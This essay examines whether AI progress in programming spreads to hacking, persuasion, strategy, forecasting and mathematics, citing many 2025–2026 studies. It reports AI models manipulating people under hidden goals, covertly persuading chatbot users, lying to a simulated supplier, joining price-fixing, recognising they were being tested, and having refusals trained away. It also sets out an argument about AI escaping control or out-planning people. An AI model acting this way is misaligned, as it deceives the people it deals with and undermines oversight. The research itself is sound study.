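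Other developers are catching up. The researcher who doubted Anthropic's explanation predicted that open models, which anyone can download, would match Mythos Preview within about a year, because the necessary training exercises are easy to recreate. AISI found that by July 2026 open models were about four months behind the best closed ones at hacking. The Decoder notes that the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The narrowing gap fits the prediction but doesn't show that training directly on hacking caused it, since open models would also catch up if better programming ability alone improved their hacking.

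### From software to people

Hacking is a favourable case for the spread of gains in AI programming ability because it is largely programming and its success is easy to check. ExploitBench scores 16 stages of an exploit without any human or AI judge. When Anthropic used similar automatic checks on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, all 112 that it reported were real.

Hacking has both advantages, so the results can't show which matters more. They also provide little evidence about skills that have neither. If AI had become superb at programming but stayed poor at hacking, that would have been strong evidence against spread to persuasion or strategy. Rapid progress in hacking is much weaker evidence for such spread, because people who expect persuasion and strategy to lag could also have predicted it. Even Reed's argument, which emphasises practice on real work, allows for a short lag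 in hacking.

Some hacking is less like programming. Irregular's CyScenarioBench, the source of the table's last row, tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage operation. The simulated networks have monitoring that responds to the attack, and simulated employees who vary in how careful they are. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, success at writing Firefox exploits rose from 9% to 52%, but success on these operations rose only from 24% to 34%. General improvement therefore seems to have helped less with planning against an opponent than with the technical work. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic used only nine scenarios and a percentage point may be harder to gain on one test than on the other. OpenAI's models improved more on CyScenarioBench, from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra, though security training may have helped.

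In simulation, AI models can already use hacking to steal money instead of earning it. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 "smart contracts" (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency) with flaws that real attackers had exploited in 2026. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. Hacking could also partly replace strategy, since an AI that could read a rival's messages would have less need to forecast the rival's actions.

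## Persuasion and manipulation

A computer can usually check within seconds whether an exploit works, but persuasion has to be tested on people, and success is harder to define. Most experiments measure only changes in stated opinion. Participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot for about ten minutes, and rate their agreement again. A control group has no persuasive conversation. If the two groups start out alike and finish with average ratings of 58 and 48, the effect is ten percentage points.

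*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. An AI trying to escape human control might have to manipulate particular people for months, including overseers with good reason to be suspicious. The typical experiment, by contrast, tests only how well a model argues for ten minutes with a paid stranger who has agreed to listen.

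### Size, training and prompts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, in which 76,977 people in Britain talked to 19 models about 707 political issues. The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points. The researchers then compared the benefit of a larger model with the benefits of other changes.

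| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in pretraining | 1.6 |
| A March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of an August 2024 one | 3.5 |
| Training for persuasion, open models | 2.3 |
| Training for persuasion, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal information about the listener | 0.4 |

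The most successful training method used about 56,000 earlier conversations to teach a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with a much larger commercial model. Training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51% and prompting by up to 27%, while a tenfold increase in model size would add about 17% to the average effect.

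Size looks less important partly because the comparison uses a single tenfold step. The models covered more than four such steps, and over that range the same trend adds more than six points, more than any change in training added. But further steps are expensive. If self-reinforcing improvement gave developers the equivalent of a thousand times more computing power, the gain on this trend would be just under five points. That gain is uncertain, because commercial models showed no reliable benefit from size.

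An earlier experiment gives a reason to expect less. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 25,982 people read messages written by 24 models. The advantage of size was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for whether a message was coherent and on topic, which the leading models already managed almost every time. Small models may therefore be less persuasive because they write badly rather than because they understand people less. The adjustment somewhat understates the benefit of size, since staying on topic is itself an ability that improves with size. The experiment also tested only single messages, so the models could not answer objections.

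The biggest gain in the table came from ordinary commercial development, between two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed. If the company wasn't trying to improve persuasion, the gains spread to it without directed training. The share of claims that were accurate was also 12.5 percentage points lower in the later version.

Directed training needed surprisingly little data. The 56,000 conversations averaged nine minutes each, so the listeners' time would cost about £100,000 at £12 an hour, the rate the group paid in later experiments. Practice with real people is neither slow nor very expensive for this skill, contrary to what Reed expects, provided the aim is a change of opinion that shows up straight away.

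It is less clear which kind of training works. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tested texts from a model with 8 billion parameters on 835 people. Training the model to imitate persuasive arguments increased its effect by 0.30 standard deviations, a modest gain. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread.) Teaching it to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments then added almost nothing. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had found nearly the reverse. Imitating successful conversations did not help, but choosing between possible replies did. Some of the difference may be because Dalmiere's team had first trained its model on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing, which probably left a lot of room for improvement.

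### Whether better models are better persuaders

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), by contrast, conclude in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that recent gains in general ability "drive a substantial increase" in persuasiveness. They ran two experiments in August and November 2025, with 19,145 participants and seven newer models. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states offer residents, talking to a chatbot raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 percentage points. A campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds with a human advocate raised it by 13.5 points. They base their conclusion on the contrast with an earlier experiment in a similar setting, which had found no significant difference between AI and campaign videos.

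If so, the most capable models should persuade best. In November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 were close together in the middle, and Grok 4 was the least persuasive. Yet Grok 4 had scored 50.7% on a broad test of expert knowledge, about twice the score of OpenAI's o3. The order also depended on the instructions. The table gives the change in the share of people agreeing with the chatbot, in percentage points.

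| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to persuade with information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 did best with one prompt and worst with the other, though its general ability was the same. The margins of error are wide, from about 5 to 11 points. But GPT-4.1 had fallen from 17.1 to 12.7 in the August experiment, where the margins were only about two points.

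Comparing older and newer models is a better test. Grok 4 took part in both experiments, so the other models can be measured against it. On raising the minimum wage, the other three companies' August models beat Grok 4 by an average of 1.2 points, and their November models beat it by 4.2. This fits the conclusion that gains in general ability matter. However, the three-point increase has a margin of error of about four points, and the chatbots argued only one side of the issue in August but both sides in November. Seven models from four companies are also too few to separate the effect of general ability from everything else that changed between releases, such as how developers trained the models to converse.

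Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, so Claude's lead is roughly what we would expect if practice at coding made models more persuasive. We would also expect it if Anthropic had trained Claude to hold a better conversation, and we can't tell from one company's models which explanation is right.

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compares 15 models on nine published tests. The models range from one with 3 billion parameters to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In most of the tests, the listener was another AI. On four of the five tests of honest persuasion, models' ranks correlated with their ranks in general ability at 0.58 to 0.90. But the tests' rankings agreed mainly in placing weak models near the bottom. Among the five most advanced models, the average correlation between two tests' rankings was zero.

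General ability therefore seems to predict whether a model is a competent persuader much better than it predicts which competent model is best. This agrees with the finding about coherent messages. However, five models is a small sample, and a model that can convince GPT-4.1 mini might not convince a person.

### Competing with experts

Early studies did not clearly show whether language models or people were more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a negligible overall difference of 0.02 standard deviations. Results varied a lot between studies. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the newest model included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

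AI has since beaten experts at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, had about eight paid hours to research them and could win £1,000. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more. The AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In another experiment, canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children asked people to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average donation by 7 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence.

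Measured against human experts, then, AI's skill at short written persuasion lags little, if at all, behind its skill at programming. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in 2023 that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion "well before" it was superhuman at general intelligence. A short lag is also consistent with Reed's argument, because this kind of persuasion takes place entirely in text.

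But the AI's lead came from writing faster. It sent 294 words per reply almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to send 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received eight more hours of coaching against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between the groups in the experiments, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones. However, Chen, Kalla and Le found no link between citing evidence and persuading people, so the mechanism isn't settled. If speed and volume explain the lead, self-reinforcing improvement may add little to it, because the AI already replies in under a second and readers can absorb only a limited amount of text.

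The comparison also covers only text conversations between strangers. Experienced politicians or salespeople might do better than debaters, especially in person, and so might someone the listener already trusts.

### Action and manipulation

Changing an opinion doesn't necessarily change what someone does. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share of people signing real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but found no sign of a correlation between the effects on attitudes and the effects on behaviour. Training a model to shift survey answers might therefore do little to make it better at getting people to act.

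Manipulative tactics don't reliably help either. In a study of 10,101 people in Britain, America and India, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, finance and health. They told some copies of the model to use tactics such as guilt and false urgency, and others not to deceive anyone. In the policy conversations, 30% of replies from the first group contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 9% from the second. Both groups changed more minds than one-sided information cards did, but they didn't differ significantly from each other. The manipulative copies did better on one measure of belief in finance and on one in health. The study couldn't test serious harm, because causing it would be unethical.

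Refusals make skill at manipulation especially hard to measure, because unwillingness can look like a lag in skill. Dementaviciute and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two models on four of the five tests of honest persuasion, but in the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation, where it often refused. When they asked GPT-5.6 Sol to argue for false claims, it corrected the claim in 64% of its answers. When it did argue as asked, it convinced the listener 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model, though it may have argued only for the claims that were easiest to defend. Someone with access to a model's weights can train the refusals away, as Dalmiere and colleagues did.

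### Influence over months

Most of the effect of a single conversation wears off. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues questioned their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was also no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

An AI that talks to the same people every day might be more persuasive. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Some of the others had one openly persuasive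 conversation at the end.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In an imaginary referendum, that would be a change of about 1 percentage point compared with 21. The chatbot had few openings for its hidden arguments. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its targets never heard about it, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to discuss the economy. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their opinions changed no more, so greater exposure didn't seem to help.

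Timing exaggerates the contrast, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that about 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect had faded at that rate, it would have been about 0.14 after a month, still four times as large as the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion.

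The experiment is good evidence that a company can't easily change its users' politics with one secret instruction. Some users noticed something and were slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot. The experiment is weaker evidence about what a capable manipulator could do, because the instructions allowed at most one mention per conversation and the chatbot couldn't learn which approach was working. A manipulator could choose its targets, bring up the subject itself and spend weeks winning someone's trust first.

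Other experiments suggest that regular or personal conversations can have effects that a political survey would miss. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations altered people's moral judgements, and that the effects grew over the next two weeks. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for advice every day for five days. Those whose chatbot knew about them from earlier conversations or a questionnaire came to seek advice and share information differently from the others. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a 28-day trial of daily conversations with ChatGPT, found that emotional support from AI shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen it. None of these experiments tested an AI pursuing its own goal with one person for months.

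Developers would also find it much harder to train AI systems for lasting influence than for quick changes of opinion, because an effect after ten months takes ten months to measure. This wait would slow every round of training unless early signs predicted the lasting effect well.

### Bargaining and deception games

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave AI agents information about what the other side wanted in a simulated negotiation. The agents understood it accurately and early on, but didn't reliably get better deals. A good negotiator who learns that a job candidate cares most about working from home would offer that in exchange for a lower salary. The agents often made this kind of concession without asking for anything they valued highly in return. The final agreement also depended heavily on the opening offers.

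These agents read the other side correctly but made poor use of what they knew. One might have expected an AI with programming skills to do roughly the opposite, planning well but misreading people. When the agents had to state each trade before proposing it, their individual offers looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

General ability seems to help in bargaining. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), models bargained with each other over supply contracts, and the more capable ones secured more of the available gains and more reliably avoided deals that would leave them worse off. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompts and training on human preferences, both aimed at bargaining, also substantially improved models' performance. People may still have the advantage, however. *LLM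 Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that people can easily exploit AI negotiators through persistence and misleading prompts, and that the models tend to concede where a person would hold out.

Researchers study deception with party games such as Mafia and Among Us, in which a few players have secret roles and must avoid suspicion. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reports an experiment in which models playing Among Us mostly gave evasive answers and seldom told outright lies. Such games are a poor guide to lag when all the players are models. As *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) points out, the resulting ratings only compare models with each other, so a model could rank first and still be easy for people to catch.

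## Strategy and forecasting

Strategy involves predicting events, carrying out long-term plans, and acting against opponents who have their own plans. A negotiator who understands the other side can still make a poor deal without these skills. Prediction is by far the best measured of the three, because a forecaster can write down a probability and later compare it with what happened.

### Scoring a forecast

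Most forecasting tests use the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives a real example. Good Judgment sells predictions by "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The day before the US elections in November, they gave the Democrat Josh Turek a 52% chance of winning a Senate seat in Iowa. Prices on Polymarket, where people bet on events, implied 43%. Turek won, so the superforecasters scored (0.52 − 1)² ≈ 0.23 and the market scored 0.32. If he had lost, they would have scored 0.27 and the market 0.18.

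Over 16 Senate races, the superforecasters had an average score of 0.086 and Polymarket had 0.101 (lower is better), counting an undecided race in Alaska as a Democratic win. Iowa accounted for about two fifths of that difference. If Turek had lost there, the superforecasters' lead would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004. It therefore takes many questions to tell two good forecasters apart.

### From GPT-4.5 to parity

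The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the main test of AI forecasting. Every two weeks it issues 500 questions about the future. Software generates half of them from data series, for example whether a measure of expected inflation will rise. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, for example whether fighting between India and Pakistan will cause at least 100 military casualties. The answers can't be in any model's training data, because they don't exist yet.

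*How well can large language models predict the future*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported in October 2025 that GPT-4.5, the best model, scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081, where lower is better. GPT-4, released almost two years before GPT-4.5, had scored 0.131. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. Extrapolating that trend gives parity with superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reported that the gap had narrowed to 0.017 by January 2026.

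In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, built by a company called Cassi AI, was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions. This was slightly earlier than the superforecasters had expected. In a survey published in February, their median forecast was that AI would beat the benchmark by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

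Many of them also thought such a win would mean little. The human scores come from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions once. Today's systems answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty, and it accepts that the comparison gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although they do better in teams. It also argues that many questions suit machines, even in the market half. For instance, forecasting whether Messi will outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup mostly requires looking up statistics. These are fair points, although Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters.

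### Beating the market price

A more damaging objection is that ForecastBench's main leaderboard lets forecasters see the market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5 mostly copied it. Its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 entries with the market in August. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with average Brier scores 0.022 and 0.017 better than the market's. Either lead would look convincing in a single test, but a few of 527 entries will look good by luck.

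The comparison is slightly harsh on the entries because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price on the question sheet and better by about 0.008 on average. But a system with web access could have looked up the newer price, and most entries lost by far more than 0.008.

The institute's own test models forecast much better when they were given the market price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, they typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. These models had no access to news, so the 51.5 understates what AI can do by itself. But when a model depends on market prices, its accuracy depends on the judgement of the people who set them.

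*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) examined 25 rounds of ForecastBench and found that leading models' forecasts added almost no information to the market price. This had not changed as models grew. In the one round with published human answers, superforecasters added at least ten times as much information as the models. If these findings are right, general improvement has made models much better at collecting and weighing public information, but hardly any better at noticing what everyone else has missed, which is largely what gives a strategist an advantage over rivals.

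### Fresh human opponents

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of an old human baseline by running new contests between people and machines. It combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast and those of the ten best bots into another, and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. On each question the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

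using the probabilities each team gave to what actually happened. Suppose the professionals gave it 60%. A score of −20 means that the bots gave it 49%, and a score of −0.26 means 59.8%.

| Season | Bots' average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

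Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals' latest lead over the bots is far too small to be significant, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The near-tie between the teams can't be the result of outdated human scores, so it is better evidence of parity than ForecastBench provides.

### How much comes from special design

The leading systems are general models inside software built for forecasting. Cassi's software breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning. It also asks a model to reconsider any forecast far from the market price. In January that last step improved its score by almost 0.01, more than half the remaining gap to the superforecasters.

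Elaborate software isn't essential, though. In the same round, xAI gave its Grok model ordinary search tools and a way to run code, averaged eight of its forecasts, and tied with Cassi. After talking to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that general models are about six months behind specialised systems. An earlier Metaculus estimate was nine months.

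So most of the progress has come from the underlying models, which supports the expectation that general gains spread. It doesn't show that practice at programming caused those gains, since developers may also have trained the models on forecasting. They could easily do that with old questions, because the answers are already known. Known answers also make old questions a poor test, since a web search can leak them. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported matching superforecasters eight months before the July announcement, but on ForecastBench questions whose outcomes were already known.

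An automated programmer could also write the special software. If that software is worth six to nine months of progress, a self-reinforcing loop in programming could produce that part of forecasting skill very quickly.

### Forecasting the effects of a choice

Strategists mostly need conditional forecasts. A government considering sanctions, for example, wants to know what will happen if it imposes them and what will happen if it doesn't. About a year before Alexander wrote, the institute had found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions. The researchers he spoke to thought AI was still worse at these than top superforecasters, but expected it to improve gradually.

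Even a correct answer to an "if" question can mislead people about cause and effect. Suppose recessions tend to follow elections that the opposition wins. The opposition may have caused them, or voters may have turned to it because the economy was already failing. Nobody can rerun history with only the election result changed. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure the effect of that decision.

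AI forecasters also do badly on at least one subject that matters to strategy, AI itself. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems that year. AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. Past frequencies are a poor guide to something changing this fast, and a self-reinforcing loop would make them a poor guide to much else.

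### Running a simulated business for a year

Planning is harder to score than prediction because a plan's result depends on many decisions. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 to run a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. The model must find suppliers, bargain by email, set prices, keep the machine stocked and pay $2 a day for the location. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the bank balance at the end.

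In a second version of the test, several models run vending machines at the same location and compete for customers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results for both versions.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance against the other two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | – |
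| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | – |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | – |

The best score has risen by about $822 a month. GPT-6 Astra made 61% more than GPT-5.6 Sol. General improvement could explain both this gain and the gains in hacking and on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

Anthropic's models fit that explanation badly. Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 made less than half as much. Fable 5.2, which had the best score on ARC-AGI-3's standard set-up in November, came only 12th here, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly.

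The model also recognised that it was being tested. It recalled the research paper describing the simulation, and it treated a bankrupt supplier as a trap and customer complaints as exam questions. This may have made it too cautious, in which case the score understates its skill. The problem will probably get worse for every simulation of this kind, because better models are more likely to recognise that they are in a simulation.

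Andon Labs has also tested models on real businesses in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where three leading models each started five businesses, with products such as funeral programmes and translations. All 15 lost money, and together they made 12 sales. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000 and no human help, and was not allowed to contact strangers to sell to them. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first, with an average loss of $89, mainly because it spent very little. Few human founders would be in profit after 77 hours either, so the experiment is too short to provide much evidence about planning.

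### Acting against opponents

When the three models competed, GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games but made 27% less than it had alone. Grok 4.7 made 25% less and Opus 5.5 made 12% less. Four games are too few to support firm conclusions.

Some of the models' tactics were dishonest. Opus 5.5 told a rival supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the invented price. Opus 5 had proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six of its games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. As with manipulation, a low score can reflect a model's willingness as well as its ability. The bluffs fooled only simulated suppliers, who couldn't check the claims with others in the trade.

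AI has played some games well against people for years. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time, so winning takes both alliances and well-timed betrayal. In 2022, before language models could do much useful programming by themselves, Meta's Cicero finished in the top tenth of regular players in an online Diplomacy league. Cicero combined a language model with a planning system that Meta had built for this one game, so its result isn't evidence that programming ability transfers to strategy. It does show that directed training can produce strategic skill early when the rules are fixed and a game ends within hours.

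Crisis simulations, in which models play governments on the brink of war, come closer to the kind of strategy that people worry about. They can show whether a model escalates or carries out its threats. They are much less useful for measuring skill, because the crises are invented and have no agreed right answer.

### Whether unpredictability limits strategy

Even a perfect forecaster gets a Brier score above zero, because some things can't be known beforehand. If p is the best probability anyone could give with the information available, and a forecaster says q, the expected score is

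p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Intelligence can reduce only the second term, the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability. For an event with a 70% chance, the first term is 0.21. A forecaster who says 60% expects to score 0.22, so perfect judgement would lower the expected score by only 0.01.

In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman used a limit of this kind to argue that AI was unlikely to take over the world by out-planning people. Their argument runs roughly like this:

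1. The world is chaotic, so extra processing power helps less and less as a plan reaches further into the future.
2. AI will far surpass people at tasks with quick, clear results, such as programming, and people will use it as a tool for those tasks.
3. An AI with long-term goals of its own would therefore face people who have the same short-term help and whose long-term judgement is not much worse.
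4. Such an AI would have no decisive advantage.

They add that the people who run large companies and governments are seldom the ones with the highest measured intelligence.

If any error in a forecaster's picture of the world doubles every month, starting with a picture a thousand times more accurate keeps the forecasts good for only about ten months longer, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. If errors grow this way in strategy, AI might catch up with the best human strategists and then stop improving.

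The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a similar prediction about forecasting. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) quotes their view that human performance is "essentially near that limit" and that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at predicting events such as elections. Alexander disagrees with them on most things but had found no decisive refutation. He expected to have a good idea within a year whether AI would level off at the standard of the best people. The summer's near-tie at Metaculus is consistent with AI either levelling off there or going on to surpass them.

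The best reply is that a small advantage in prediction can be worth a great deal if it can be used repeatedly. In the earlier example of an event with a 70% chance, if the market price is 60%, a better forecaster can pay 60 cents for a bet worth 70 cents on average. That is an average return of 17%, although the two Brier scores differ by only 0.01. The founder of one AI forecasting company told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on a prediction market. He didn't expect to repeat it, because the easy profits were gone and other people's AIs were now competing for the rest. Barak and Edelman would expect competitors to catch up in this way.

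An AI could pursue a strategy without foreseeing ten years by acting on what it can predict this month, seeing what happens and planning again. If it is much better than people at hacking or research, as Barak and Edelman allow, each month's gains give it more money and options for the next. Their third step also assumes that people's AI tools are trustworthy and that people act on the advice in time, which a board that meets every quarter might not do.

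The argument therefore works well against the threat of a secret master plan that has to go right for a decade, but is much weaker against the threat of an opponent with only slightly better long-range judgement that acts faster and corrects its mistakes sooner.

Human judgement may also be less special than it seems. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but he changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). He now thinks that people often use judgement as a substitute for analysis they don't have time to do, and that an AI can simply do the analysis. He works with an AI forecasting company, but his explanation fits the way these systems work.

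### How far strategy lags behind programming

AI's short-range forecasting has lagged only slightly behind its programming. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the main university programming contest, one more than the best human team. Bots roughly matched professional forecasters at Metaculus between January and August 2026, about four to eleven months later. There may be no lag at all if forecasting is compared with a programmer's whole job, which AI still can't do unaided.

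That estimate covers questions that resolve within months and have plenty of public information available. On questions about what effect a choice would have, AI was apparently still worse than top superforecasters in November 2026, so the lag there is longer by an unknown amount.

We can't yet date planning in the same way. The vending-machine leaderboard compares models only with each other, so a balance of $15,515 could be far above or far below what a competent shopkeeper would make. Having a few dozen experienced traders play the same simulation would provide a human baseline fairly cheaply. In contests between opponents, the lag was negative for Diplomacy, where Meta built a specialized system, but nobody has measured it for general models against skilled people in business or politics. There are also no scores for strategy over several years, because today's models haven't existed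 long enough.

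## Technology research

In some technology research, as in long-term strategy, results take years to arrive. A new drug needs trials in patients, for example, and a new alloy has to hold up in use. But in much of mathematics, theoretical computer science and cryptography (the making and breaking of codes), a computer can check the result. If quick checking is what lets AI catch up with human experts, AI should be much further along in these fields than in fields that depend on physical experiments.

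### From the unit distance conjecture to the Riemann hypothesis

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that a slightly skewed square grid was close to the best arrangement. The number of such pairs in that grid grows only barely faster than n, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*. OpenAI said its model found arrangements with more such pairs than the grid, by a factor of n to some fixed power.

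Nine outside mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, checked the argument, published a shorter version and traced its crucial ideas to earlier mathematicians. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, agrees in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". One of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, thought AI's advantage was partly that it can work for longer in difficult territory without getting overwhelmed. Bloom and others soon used techniques similar to those in the model's proof to settle another of Erdős's problems, as Smithsonian Magazine reported.

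The next notable result was a cryptographic attack on HAWK, a method of signing digital messages that its designers meant to withstand even quantum computers. The US standards agency was considering HAWK, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found the attack, which effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. For the smallest keys, the expected number of steps in an attack fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed HAWK.

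The researcher who supervised the work knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Two copies of Claude, working as a pair, found the key idea. One dismissed it too early as infeasible, but the other worked out how to use it, and after exchanging messages they agreed that the attack worked.

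Results then came much faster. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. *Open No More* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October that solved 372 open problems. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. A human expert mattered more here than in the attack on HAWK. Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end.

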